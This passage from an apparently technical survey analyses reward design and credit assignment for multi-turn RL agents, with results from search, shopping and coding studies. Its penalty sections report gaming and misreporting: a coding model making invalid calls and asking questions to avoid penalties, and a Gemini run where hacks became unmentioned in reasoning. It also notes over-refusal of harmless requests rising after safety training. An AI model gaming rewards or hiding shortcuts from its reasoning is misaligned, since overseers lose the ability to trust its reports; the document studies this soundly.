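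MT-GRPO reached 50.1% exact matches on the validation set, compared with 33.5% for GRPO trained on the sum of the same rewards. GRPO trained on outcome rewards alone scored 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%, and its model made no valid searches. Because that baseline failed, the 33.5% is the better comparison.

Most of the 16.6-point gain came from the answering turn, where MT-GRPO uses the outcome advantage without mixing in credit for the search. Searching improved less, with results containing the answer for about 79% of questions under MT-GRPO and 74% under GRPO with added rewards. But MT-GRPO also normalises the search and outcome rewards separately, as GDPO does, and the comparison did not include GDPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from the separate normalisation rather than from treating the turns differently.

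### Rewards at the end of each turn in PPO

PPO can credit turns without branching because its value network predicts the reward still to come from any point. Wei and colleagues place each search reward on the last token of its turn and the outcome reward on the last token of the rollout. In their search experiments, which do not discount later rewards, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge t} r_l - V_t$$

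where $r_l$ is the reward at token $l$ and $V_t$ is the network's prediction. They call this MT-PPO.

Placement would make no difference with a perfect value network. If the trainer added the search reward at the end of the rollout, the sum of rewards for every later token would include it. But the search results are already in the text by then, so a perfect network would include the same amount in its prediction, and the two would cancel. The benefit of placing rewards by turn must therefore come from making the prediction easier for an imperfect network to learn.

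The gain on search tasks was small. Averaged over seven question sets, exact-match accuracy was 44.7% for MT-PPO, 43.2% for outcome-only PPO and 42.9% for PPO with all rewards given at the end. The last figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different search reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward placement. MT-PPO's turn rewards also covered format, and 99.9% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 89.5% under outcome-only PPO. Better formatting could account for much of the 1.5-point lead. The evidence that MT-PPO is more stable is stronger, and comes from training curves covering five runs per method.

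Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each rollout into single-turn examples. With a reward for each turn, accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 33.5% when they split the rollouts the same way but rewarded only the outcome. The models trained with turn rewards often scored well on those rewards but still answered wrongly, which is the risk of treating turns as completely separate.

The gap was larger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. MT-PPO solved 65.6% of puzzles, PPO with all rewards given at the end solved 50.8%, and outcome-only PPO solved 38.3%. Each puzzle had one box, so the agent received the bonus for putting a box on its target only when it solved the puzzle. The other turn rewards covered format and a small penalty for each unfinished step, and gave little information about which moves were good. The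 improvement is consistent with the explanation that the value network had an easier task, but the results table gives only one figure per method.

### Turn values and token values

Credit can be finer than the reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train agents for online shopping and other tasks without needing a separate score for each turn. Their value network makes two kinds of prediction, one before each complete response and one before each token. From these they compute a turn advantage and a token advantage for token $j$ of turn $k$, and combine them as

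$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \text{mean}_j(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the token adjustment. Subtracting the mean token advantage keeps the average across the response equal to the turn advantage. Suppose the turn advantage is 0.5 and three tokens have advantages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Adding the two levels directly would give 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, which would count the response's success twice.

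The main ablation used WebShop and a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Credit used to update the model | Value network learned | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Both levels | 67.4% |
| Turn | Both levels | 59.8% |
| Turn plus token | Both levels | 55.0% |
| Turn plus centred token | Both levels | 72.8% |
| Token | Token only | 44.8% |
| Turn | Turn only | 68.0% |

Centring changed the result by 17.8 points, but the full method leads the best single-level version by only 4.8. Training the value network on both levels raised the result for token credit by 22.6 points and lowered the result for turn credit by 8.2. The main results repeat measurements only on different samples from the same trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The designer must also choose the weight $\alpha$, which ranges from 0.25 to 3 across the four benchmarks.

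Chen and colleagues also trained several methods on Sokoban with sparse and dense rewards. Dense rewards raised GRPO's success rate from 28.7% to 60.9%, barely changed turn-level PPO's (78.1% and 78.7%), and lowered *VETTA*'s from 84.9% to 80.7% and GiGPO's from 63.8% to 47.7%. This suggests that frequent rewards and finer credit assignment are partly substitutes. An algorithm that can already trace the outcome to particular turns has less to gain from intermediate rewards, and those rewards can steer training away from the desired outcome.

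### Separating search from answering

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, explain when outcome-only GRPO fails to reward finding evidence. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the advantages of all the rollouts that found evidence add up to

$$\sum_{\text{found}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where $n$ is the group size, $p$ is the share of rollouts that found evidence and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $\Delta$ is the accuracy of rollouts that found evidence minus the accuracy of those that didn't. In the surfboard group both accuracies are 50%, so the sum is zero. If the model guesses well from memory or misreads what it finds, $\Delta$ can even be negative, and GRPO then discourages finding evidence.

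They saw signs of this in Search-R1, a standard recipe for training search agents with outcome rewards. On one set of multi-step questions, training raised accuracy while the share of correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Between 38% and 51% of the tokens in searches leading up to the first useful result came from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA) keeps the outcome advantage and adjusts it by at most 10%, depending on what each part of the rollout achieved. It treats searches up to the first useful result, later searches and the final answer differently:

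$$A_{\text{token}} = A + 0.2\,|A|\,P\,\lambda\,c$$

$P$ is 1 or -1 and sets the direction of the adjustment, $\lambda$ sets its size for each case, and $c$, at most 0.5, is larger for tokens where the model made a decisive choice. At the largest value of $c$, rollout B's good search gets -0.95, its repeated search -1.02 and its wrong answer -1.10, while the good search in A gets 1.05. GCA still discourages B's good search, but the values for the two good searches now add up to 0.10 instead of zero. Over many groups, small adjustments in a consistent direction can have more effect than large ones that cancel.

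The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven question sets.

| Training | Exact match | Rollouts that found the answer | Correct answers backed by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.4% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| GCA | 43.1% | 64.7% | 93.4% |
| GCA, same $c$ for all tokens in a segment | 42.0% | 57.9% | 87.6% |
| GCA, all searches treated alike | 40.3% | 53.8% | 82.0% |

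Separating the useful searches from the later ones contributed more than picking out decisive tokens. GCA raised exact matches from 46.3% to 52.6% on a 30-billion-parameter model. The GCA figures are averages over three training runs, while Liu and colleagues report no variation between runs for Search-R1.

GCA excludes a rollout from the update when its answer is correct but the document collection doesn't contain it, the one change GCA makes that isn't limited to 10%. This removes the reward for the lucky guesses that Zhao and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues did not test every rule separately, so the exclusion may account for some of the gain.

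The method also seems sensitive to the size of the adjustment. On the larger model, reducing $\lambda$ by a quarter lowered exact matches from 52.6% to 48.0%, and raising it by a quarter lowered them to 46.8%. Either the chosen $\lambda$ is close to ideal or results vary by several points between training runs. A version without the limit collapsed within 145 steps.

### Practising single turns

If the correct next action is known, a trainer can train on one turn at a time and avoid dividing credit among turns. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined this with outcome training in an eight-billion-parameter agent from the Chinese company Kuaishou. In outcome training, a complete rollout receives a reward of 1 if its format is correct and it completes the task, and 0 otherwise. In turn-level training, the model sees the task and the previous tool calls and writes only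 the next message. That message receives a reward of 1 if its tool name, parameters and data fields all match the known correct call.

For the surfboard question, the trainer could supply the search results and have the model practise only the answer. GRPO would then compare answers based on the same evidence and assign no advantage to the search. This avoids the exponential growth in computation that MT-GRPO requires, but it works only where one sequence of calls is known to be correct. An exact-match check also rejects a different call that would have worked equally well. A model that always starts from correct earlier calls gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which is one reason to keep outcome training as well.

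On τ-bench, a test with simulated customers, the finished agent scored 56.7% on retail tasks and 41.5% on airline tasks, compared with 54.8% and 32.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The team also merged several separately trained models and published no comparison with and without the turn-level reward. *Klear-AgentForge* shows that a working system can mix the two kinds of training, but not that this works better than either kind alone.

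### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for progress can be exploited when losing progress isn't penalised. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Each lap of a circle 40 metres across takes the rider about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres back. At one point per metre of approach, the rider earns about 40 points per lap without ever reaching the goal.

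The remedy is to deduct for moving away exactly what the rider earned for approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) made this general in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They define a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state $s$ is, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

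$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Every rollout from the same starting state gets this amount, so the best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it. The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the shaping term to use the same discount as the task. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of reward for moving between states changes the best policy in some environment, so no other form is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the environment is unknown.

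For the surfboard question, the potential could be 1 once the assistant has found the fee and return to 0 when it answers. With no discount, finding the fee earns 1, and the answering turn then loses 1 whether or not the answer is right. The totals for the four rollouts are 1, 0, 1 and 0, exactly the outcome rewards. GRPO with one advantage per rollout therefore produces the same update as before, so correct shaping is harmless but also useless to it. A turn-level method can benefit if it gives a turn's own reward more weight than later ones. (M-ASK's turn rewards telescope in a similar way.)

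The theorem is about which policy is best, not which policy a particular algorithm will learn. If the algorithm rescales the rewards before using them, a total that leaves the best policy unchanged does little to stop the algorithm from learning a worse one.

### A prediction reward that ruined its agents

Yu Wang tested such a case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the study of prediction rewards mentioned earlier. It covers 74 training runs with different settings on ALFWorld, WebShop and a synthetic world of rooms and devices. Wang registered predictions before the corresponding runs finished, and several were wrong, including one that the largest model would collapse last.

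At each step, the agent predicts features of what it will see next, such as its location and whether objects will be visible. A program scores the prediction from 0 to 1. If $\Phi_t$ is the score at step $t$, the extra reward is

$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The sum telescopes to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, so it cannot change a rollout's total by more than $\lambda$, which is usually 0.1, whereas the reward for success is 10. The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping does not apply here, despite the similar form, for two reasons. The potential scores the agent's own prediction, so it depends on the policy as well as the state of the world. It also does not return to zero at the end.

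The small bound also fails to keep the update small. Suppose every rollout in a group fails. Rollout $i$ then has a total of $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the shared reward for failure and $s_i$ is its summed change in prediction score. The group mean is $C + \lambda\bar{s}$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$. GRPO's advantage is therefore

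$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient cancels, so reducing $\lambda$ leaves the update unchanged until $\lambda\sigma_s$ becomes comparable with the tiny constant in the denominator or with other differences in reward. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, so the cancellation is exact only when those penalties don't vary within the group.

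Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and normalised all the steps in a group together. This makes the problem worse, because an advantage can reach about 14 in a pool of 200 steps, compared with at most 1.5 in a group of four complete rollouts. The algorithm also uses only the individual changes in score, not their bounded total.

To test the algebra, Wang trained a four-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with three coefficients. Success is the average of the last six validation checks.

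| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

The same model reached 49.5% without the prediction reward. When Wang kept the reward at 0.1 but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6%. With neither the division nor the prediction reward, success was 52.6%, so the reward did not improve success even without the division.

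The collapsed agents made their world easy to predict. In a replay of a smaller model, the agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. Its predictions were perfect and it made almost no invalid moves, but it never completed a task. The title refers to an old puzzle in which an agent that tries to avoid surprise should prefer to sit in a dark room.

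Fading out the reward helped only if it happened early. On a slow schedule, success began to fall while $\lambda$ was still about 0.068, and it did not recover as $\lambda$ approached zero. A faster schedule, which finished before the decline began, ended at 40.1% success. Removing the division after the collapse didn't help either, and success was 0% at all eleven checks over the next 50 steps. The problem has to be caught before the collapse, and Wang proposes an early-warning rule for this.

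GiGPO compares actions at the level of steps but still divides by the spread within a group, and its success rate also fell to 0%. With the same reward, PPO, RLOO and a method that normalises over the whole batch avoided the collapse, scoring between 37.5% and 48.4%. The collapse also requires a reward that the agent can learn to raise. When Wang replaced the reward with random numbers that varied as much, success fell to 23.4% but never settled at zero.

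The result on WebShop was similar, although strict all-fail groups do not form there because its scores are graded. With a small catalogue, success was 60.4% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. In the synthetic world, the smaller model succeeded so rarely, with or without the reward, that its success rate could not fall much.

All the main comparisons used Qwen3 models at a quarter of the usual training budget. Under these conditions, the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the division without another safeguard.

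## What do penalties teach a model to do instead?

A penalty makes one action less rewarding but doesn't specify what to do instead. Suppose the airline's assistant earns 1 for moving the right booking, loses 1 for moving the wrong one and gets 0 if it moves nothing. If its guesses are right 40% of the time, guessing has an expected reward of -0.2, so doing nothing is better. Asking which booking to move might raise the share of right bookings to 90% and the expected reward to 0.8, but training can reinforce asking only if the assistant does it in some of its rollouts. Otherwise the assistant learns to do nothing. Models in published cases have also avoided penalties by producing output the penalty didn't cover, or by hiding the behaviour that triggered it.

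### Broken calls and convenient questions

Cursor, a coding tool, trains its model Composer partly on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn users' reactions to the current version into rewards, update the model, test it and release the new version, as often as every five hours.

Composer's developers at first discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

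A discarded example doesn't enter the update, so training never directly reinforced the broken calls. They could spread anyway, because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of the others. Suppose Composer attempts a hard task 99% of the time and makes a broken call 1% of the time, and each update on a failed attempt lowers the odds of attempting by 5%. After 100 such updates, it makes a broken call 63% of the time. On easy tasks, successful attempts have positive advantages, so broken calls become rarer, which would explain why they appeared where failure was likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

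The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its edits determined part of its reward, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often useful, and the ask-before-coding run penalised guessing to get more of them. But in Cursor's reward the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

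They publish neither version of the formula, but a simple example shows what the change had to do. If an edit scores 1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, and a question scores 0, editing has the higher expected reward only when the user would keep the edit more than half the time. A penalty of 0.3 for an unnecessary question lowers that threshold to 35%.

Both faults lay in how Cursor converted users' behaviour into rewards, so having real users judge the work didn't prevent them, even though Jackson and colleagues argue that it makes reward hacking harder to get away with.

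Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions two more behaviours that appeared during training. The model left long chains of reasoning in code comments, or used no tool except the terminal. The reward included a length penalty that weighted thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately. If thinking tokens had the larger weight, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty, but the report gives neither the weights nor a cause.

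### A penalty for bad searches

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, measured search avoidance directly. They trained a three-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with up to five searches. Each search gets a score for how much its results raise the model's confidence in the correct answer $a^*$, compared with random documents from other questions:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{real}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{random}_j)$$

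After some filtering, the method multiplies this score by 0.3, divides it by the number of tokens in the query, and adds the result to the advantage of each query token. A negative score therefore penalises a bad search. The standard version first multiplies negative scores by 0.1. The table gives average exact-match accuracy over seven question sets.

| Treatment of the search score | Accuracy |
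|---|---|
| Standard: negative scores at one tenth | 43.0% |
| Small scores not filtered out | 41.6% |
| Not divided by query length | 40.8% |
| No search score | 40.3% |
| Negative scores at full strength | 39.1% |

With full-strength penalties, the agent did worse than with no search score. It started out searching about as often as the standard agent but dropped to about one search per rollout, while the standard agent settled at 1.85. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points on questions that need several searches and 3.0 points on the others. These variants appear to be single runs, but the standard deviation across three runs of the standard version was only 0.5 points.

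Liang and colleagues attribute the avoidance to occasional large negative scores for badly worded queries early in training. They describe the agent as giving up searching altogether, although the measured search rate levelled off near one. The average scores may explain why the agent kept making a first search. At the start of training, first searches scored about 0.45 and second searches about zero, so a second search risked a penalty for no average gain.

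Some penalties also applied to good searches. In one example, the model could already give the correct completion date for the Eiffel Tower, 1889. A sensible search returned a page that also mentioned 1887, which lowered the model's confidence in 1889 and gave the search a score of -0.24. To filter out such cases, the standard version sets scores between -0.5 and 0.5 to zero. Removing the penalty completely gave lower accuracy than keeping a tenth of it.

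When Liang and colleagues stopped dividing the bonus for positive scores by query length, every token in a good query received the full bonus. At a score of 1.5, each token gets 0.45, so the total is 2.25 for a five-token query and 9 for a twenty-token query. The agent began writing abnormally long queries, which found less useful documents.

### Good searches in failed attempts

Under GRPO, a good search before a wrong answer can get a negative advantage even when the reward contains no deductions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how often this happens. For each question, they collected every document that the correct rollouts found. They counted a search in a penalised rollout as likely correct if all its results were in that collection.

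For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalised search turns passed this test. The share was higher in early turns, which leave more room for a later mistake.

Their correction reduces the negative advantage $A_s$ of a search turn according to $c_s$, the share of its results that are in the collection:

$$\tilde{A}_s = A_s(1 - c_s) \quad \text{if } A_s < 0$$

If two of the three results are in the collection, an advantage of -0.9 becomes -0.3. The correction doesn't apply to repeated or nearly identical queries, because the model could otherwise easily avoid the penalty by issuing them.

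In the surfboard example, rollout B found the fee but answered wrongly. Rollout A found the same page and answered correctly, so the advantage of B's search rises from -1 to 0. But rollout C guessed correctly after finding nothing useful, so its irrelevant documents enter the collection too. If rollout D found the same documents before guessing wrongly, the penalty is also removed from its bad search. The correction is therefore less reliable on questions that the model can often guess.

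Wu and colleagues also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the rollouts in a group, but not necessarily over their tokens. Making a wrong answer less likely raises the probability of everything else, including nonsense. The models first produced a mixture of letters and symbols, then repeated the same word over and over. For the answering turn, the team therefore scales up the positive advantages in each group until they match the negative ones. If the negative advantages add up to -6 and the positive ones to 4, the team multiplies each positive one by 1.5.

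They also stopped training the model on the marker that opens its reasoning, because that marker appears in both good and bad rollouts. The table compares the full method with standard GRPO on average F1 across seven question sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO collapsed at | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | step 58 of 205 | 56.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | step 292 of 410 | 52.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.75 | step 40 of 205 | 51.34 |

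None of the three models collapsed under the full method. LLD, another technique for preventing collapse, reached 54.70 on the 7B model, so much of the gain over GRPO probably comes from longer stable training rather than fairer treatment of searches.

### Fixed, per-call, multiplicative and capped penalties

The shape of a penalty determines what one more failure costs, and so which alternative is cheapest.

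| Shape | Cost of one more failure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everything for the first, nothing after that | Further failures are free |
| Per call | The same each time | A long success can score below a failure |
| Multiplicative | A share of the outcome reward | Failed attempts lose nothing |
| Capped above a threshold | Nothing, then a steady charge, then nothing | No pressure beyond the cap |

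Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, combine several of these shapes. Their agent plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to ingredients that a chemist can buy. An incomplete route scores -1.0, and a rollout without a single valid tool call scores -1.5. A complete route scores 1 minus charges for using many calls to a reaction-prediction model, for long routes and for bad turns. The first two charges have the form

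$$\delta(x) = \min\left(0.3,\ 0.02\,\max(0,\ x - 20)\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of prediction calls or the depth of the route in reaction steps. The first 20 calls are free, the 21st costs 0.02, and the charge reaches its cap at 35. Training limits routes to 30 steps, so the depth charge never exceeds 0.2 and its cap has no effect.

Because the penalty for calls is capped, a complete route with no bad turns scores at least 0.5, and the agent never gains by giving up on a long search. Without the cap, a complete route that took 120 calls would score -1.0, the same as a failure. The drawback is that the 36th call and all later ones add no penalty.

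Each bad turn incurs a penalty of 0.05, with no cap on the total. After 31 bad turns, a complete route with the maximum penalties for calls and depth would score below a failed search. This is probably rare, because although rollouts can last 90 turns, the environment stops those that make no progress. The penalty for bad turns applies only to complete routes, so a failed search that made at least one valid call scores the same however many malformed calls it made.

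Multiplicative penalties have no effect on complete failures. Wu and colleagues multiply F1 by 1 if the output has the right format and by 0 if it doesn't, so bad formatting takes a full point from a perfect answer but nothing from one that already scores 0. The tool penalty tested in *ProMMSearchAgent* multiplies the outcome by 0.9, which also leaves a score of 0 unchanged. Penalties behind a gate likewise have no effect while the gate is closed. A fixed deduction lowers the reward for failed attempts too, so it discourages malformed calls more strongly in a model that usually fails.

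Cursor uses a curve that keeps rising but flattens out:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. This discourages wasted effort on easy requests, while the penalty grows more slowly as a long task continues.

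The penalty's shape matters less when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts complete a route and only one exceeds the allowance of unpenalised calls, a penalty of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.3. The allowance still helps, because rollouts with 12 and 18 calls get the same reward and neither affects the update. Cursor omits this division because it would let small differences in behaviour dominate groups whose rollouts are equally correct.

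### A length charge larger than the reward

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use a threshold without a cap. They train agents to carry out harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. A judge model compares every pair of rollouts in a group of four, which gives each rollout between 0 and 3 points, and correct formatting adds up to 2. The length charge for a turn of $L$ tokens is

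$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{L - 400}{400}\right)$$

A 2,400-token turn receives a 5-point penalty, equal to the most a rollout can earn from safety and formatting combined. At 1,600 tokens, the penalty equals the full range of the judge's score.

Suppose the judge ranks four well-formatted rollouts without ties, and the best one contains a 2,400-token turn while the others stay under 400. The table gives their GRPO advantages.

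| Judge's ranking | No length charge | Charge capped at 0.3 | Uncapped charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.34 | 1.25 | -1.52 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Third | -0.45 | -0.42 | 0.51 |
| Worst | -1.34 | -1.40 | -0.17 |

The uncapped penalty discourages the best rollout more than any other in the group. It also nearly removes the training signal against the worst rollout, which may have carried out a dangerous request.

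The trained agents show no clear sign of this damage. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on harmless tasks, enough for a penalty of 1.93. Training reduced the average to 262 tokens. After training, the model almost never used the optional safety-check block, but it refused 89% of harmful tasks, up from 86%. On a separate benchmark, it completed 85% of harmless tasks, up from 44%. However, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 23%.

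Agarwal and colleagues never trained without the length penalty, so it is unclear how much of this the penalty caused. They also trained this model only once. Qwen2.5-7B averaged under 200 tokens per turn both before and after training. Its turns got longer, as one would expect when the penalty starts at 400 tokens.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

A model can also keep a penalised behaviour but stop showing signs of it. Google disclosed such a case in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning a model wrote before its answers.

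*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from the report. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

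The 61% fall refers to wording, and the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (89 mentioned in the reasoning and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 mentioned and 46 silent). In that case, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by about a tenth, so anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining.

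In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording.

Misleading reasoning can also develop without such a penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misleading reasoning in models trained with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference copy. The models learned to hack their tasks while their reasoning described solving them properly. One possible reason is that ordinary-looking reasoning is closer to what the reference copy would write, so it incurs a smaller KL penalty.

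### Reliable detection and a better alternative

Whether a penalty discourages a shortcut depends on how much more often the detector flags the shortcut than proper work. Let $g$ be the extra reward from the shortcut, $d$ the chance that the detector catches it and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags proper work. A penalty of size $P$ makes proper work the better choice only if

$$P\,(d - f) > g$$

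Suppose a shortcut earns 0.5 more reward than proper work, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of proper work. If the detector catches 90% of openly discussed shortcuts, a penalty above 0.625 makes them less rewarding than proper work on average. If it catches only 20% of silent ones, the penalty has to exceed 5. A penalty of 1 therefore favours concealment, because silent shortcuts still earn more than proper work while open ones earn less. Raising the penalty to 5 would lower the average reward for proper work by 0.5 through false alarms. If doing nothing can't trigger the detector, the higher penalty makes doing nothing more attractive, much as not searching became in *IG-Search*.

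xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind in a production model. A language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward of rollouts that contain it. Grading by severity can keep the deduction for a small lapse small, but the judge still has to recognise the behaviour.

Even with perfect detection, the update can reinforce better behaviour only if the rollouts include it. If the airline's assistant never asks a question in a group of rollouts, a penalty for wrong bookings can only favour lucky guesses and doing nothing.

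Zhu and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that it matters what the model can do instead. The penalty for deep routes discourages the agent from following one chain of reactions too far. In the full version, the agent can instead try several reactions for the same molecule at once, but in a restricted version it can apply only one per step. The table gives the percentage of 190 target molecules solved, with and without the depth penalty.

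| Prediction calls allowed | Several reactions, with / without charge | One reaction, with / without charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.42 / 54.95 | 52.21 / 52.32 |
| 100 | 70.53 / 64.84 | 63.37 / 62.84 |
| 200 | 78.63 / 73.79 | 71.58 / 72.00 |
| 500 | 85.05 / 81.26 | 79.05 / 77.37 |

The penalty raised the full agent's success rate by 3.5 to 5.7 points. For the restricted agent, it made almost no difference up to 200 calls and added 1.7 points at 500. Without the penalty, the full agent's successful searches often ran to the maximum depth of 30. With it, the agent found more of its solutions at shallow depth, by trying other reactions instead of going deeper.

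## How can a trainer tell which components are working?

The total reward can rise even when one component has no effect, another has saturated and a penalty has led the model to hide the penalised behaviour. Trainers therefore have to check each component separately. The checks that take the least compute come before training. The most compute-intensive ones need extra training runs, so it makes sense to keep them for components that already look suspicious.

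### Score hand-made rollouts

The first check is the ranking test described earlier for choosing weights, applied to a few complete rollouts written by hand. The set should include rollouts that are right and well behaved, right and badly behaved, wrong and well behaved, and empty. For the ask-before-coding reward, the scoring code that Amazon published gives these totals:

| Hand-made rollout | Total |
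|---|---|
| Asks first, passes every test | 1.6 |
| Guesses, passes every test | 0.6 |
| Asks first, passes no test | 0.6 |
| Empty reply | 0 |
| Guesses, passes no test | -0.4 |

Besides the tie in the middle, the list shows that an empty reply scores higher than a failed guess. A guess has to pass 40% of the tests to score as high as an empty reply. If the model rarely asks and its guesses usually fail, training could push it towards empty replies.

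This check comes from work on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of nine published reward functions, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

The same paper also uses a stricter test, which calculates how likely success must be before a risky action beats a safe one. Suppose an airline's assistant earns 1 for moving the right booking, -1 for moving the wrong one and 0 for handing the request to a human. It then earns more on average by moving a booking whenever it is more than 50% sure it has the right one. To raise that threshold to 90%, the airline has to increase the penalty for moving the wrong booking from 1 to 9. By this test, none of the nine driving rewards set a higher safety standard than the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and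 17.

If training discounts later rewards, the check should discount them too, because the discount helps determine the ranking, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out. At a discount of 0.9 per turn, a success worth 1 on the tenth turn counts for 0.39 at the start, less than a first-turn bonus of 0.6.

A trainer can sometimes spot a bad reward from a few rollouts, but can't establish from so few that a reward is good. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which trains agents for a racing game, agreement with a judge's earlier preferences helped predict which trained agents the judge would prefer, but the predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons.

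### Plant errors to test the scorer

The hand-made rollouts should go through the real scorer. A program known to be correct should get full marks for correctness, and if it gets 0, the scorer is broken. Amazon's example code returns 0 when the test process crashes or times out, the same score as for wrong code, so a trainer should log those cases separately. Amazon recommends checking how many tests ran. Otherwise a program that passes 2 of 10 hidden tests could add 90 trivial tests of its own and score 92 out of 100.

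The next step is to damage correct rollouts on purpose. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) did this for two benchmarks whose scorers also supply training rewards. AppWorld's scorer rejected all 168 rollouts with missing or wrong work. But when Abrich repeated the last action of a correct rollout, the scorer accepted six rollouts with an unwanted extra, such as a second payment request to the same person. WorkArena's scorer, called once after a form was submitted, accepted all 36 rollouts that had filled in an unrequested field.

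A separate check of the final state has to confirm that each planted error took effect. AppWorld accepted 39 repeated actions, but 33 of them added nothing that Abrich's check could count, which left six real failures. Requiring the right number of new records fixed those six without rejecting any correct run. Abrich chose the edits after reading the scorers' code, so these counts don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

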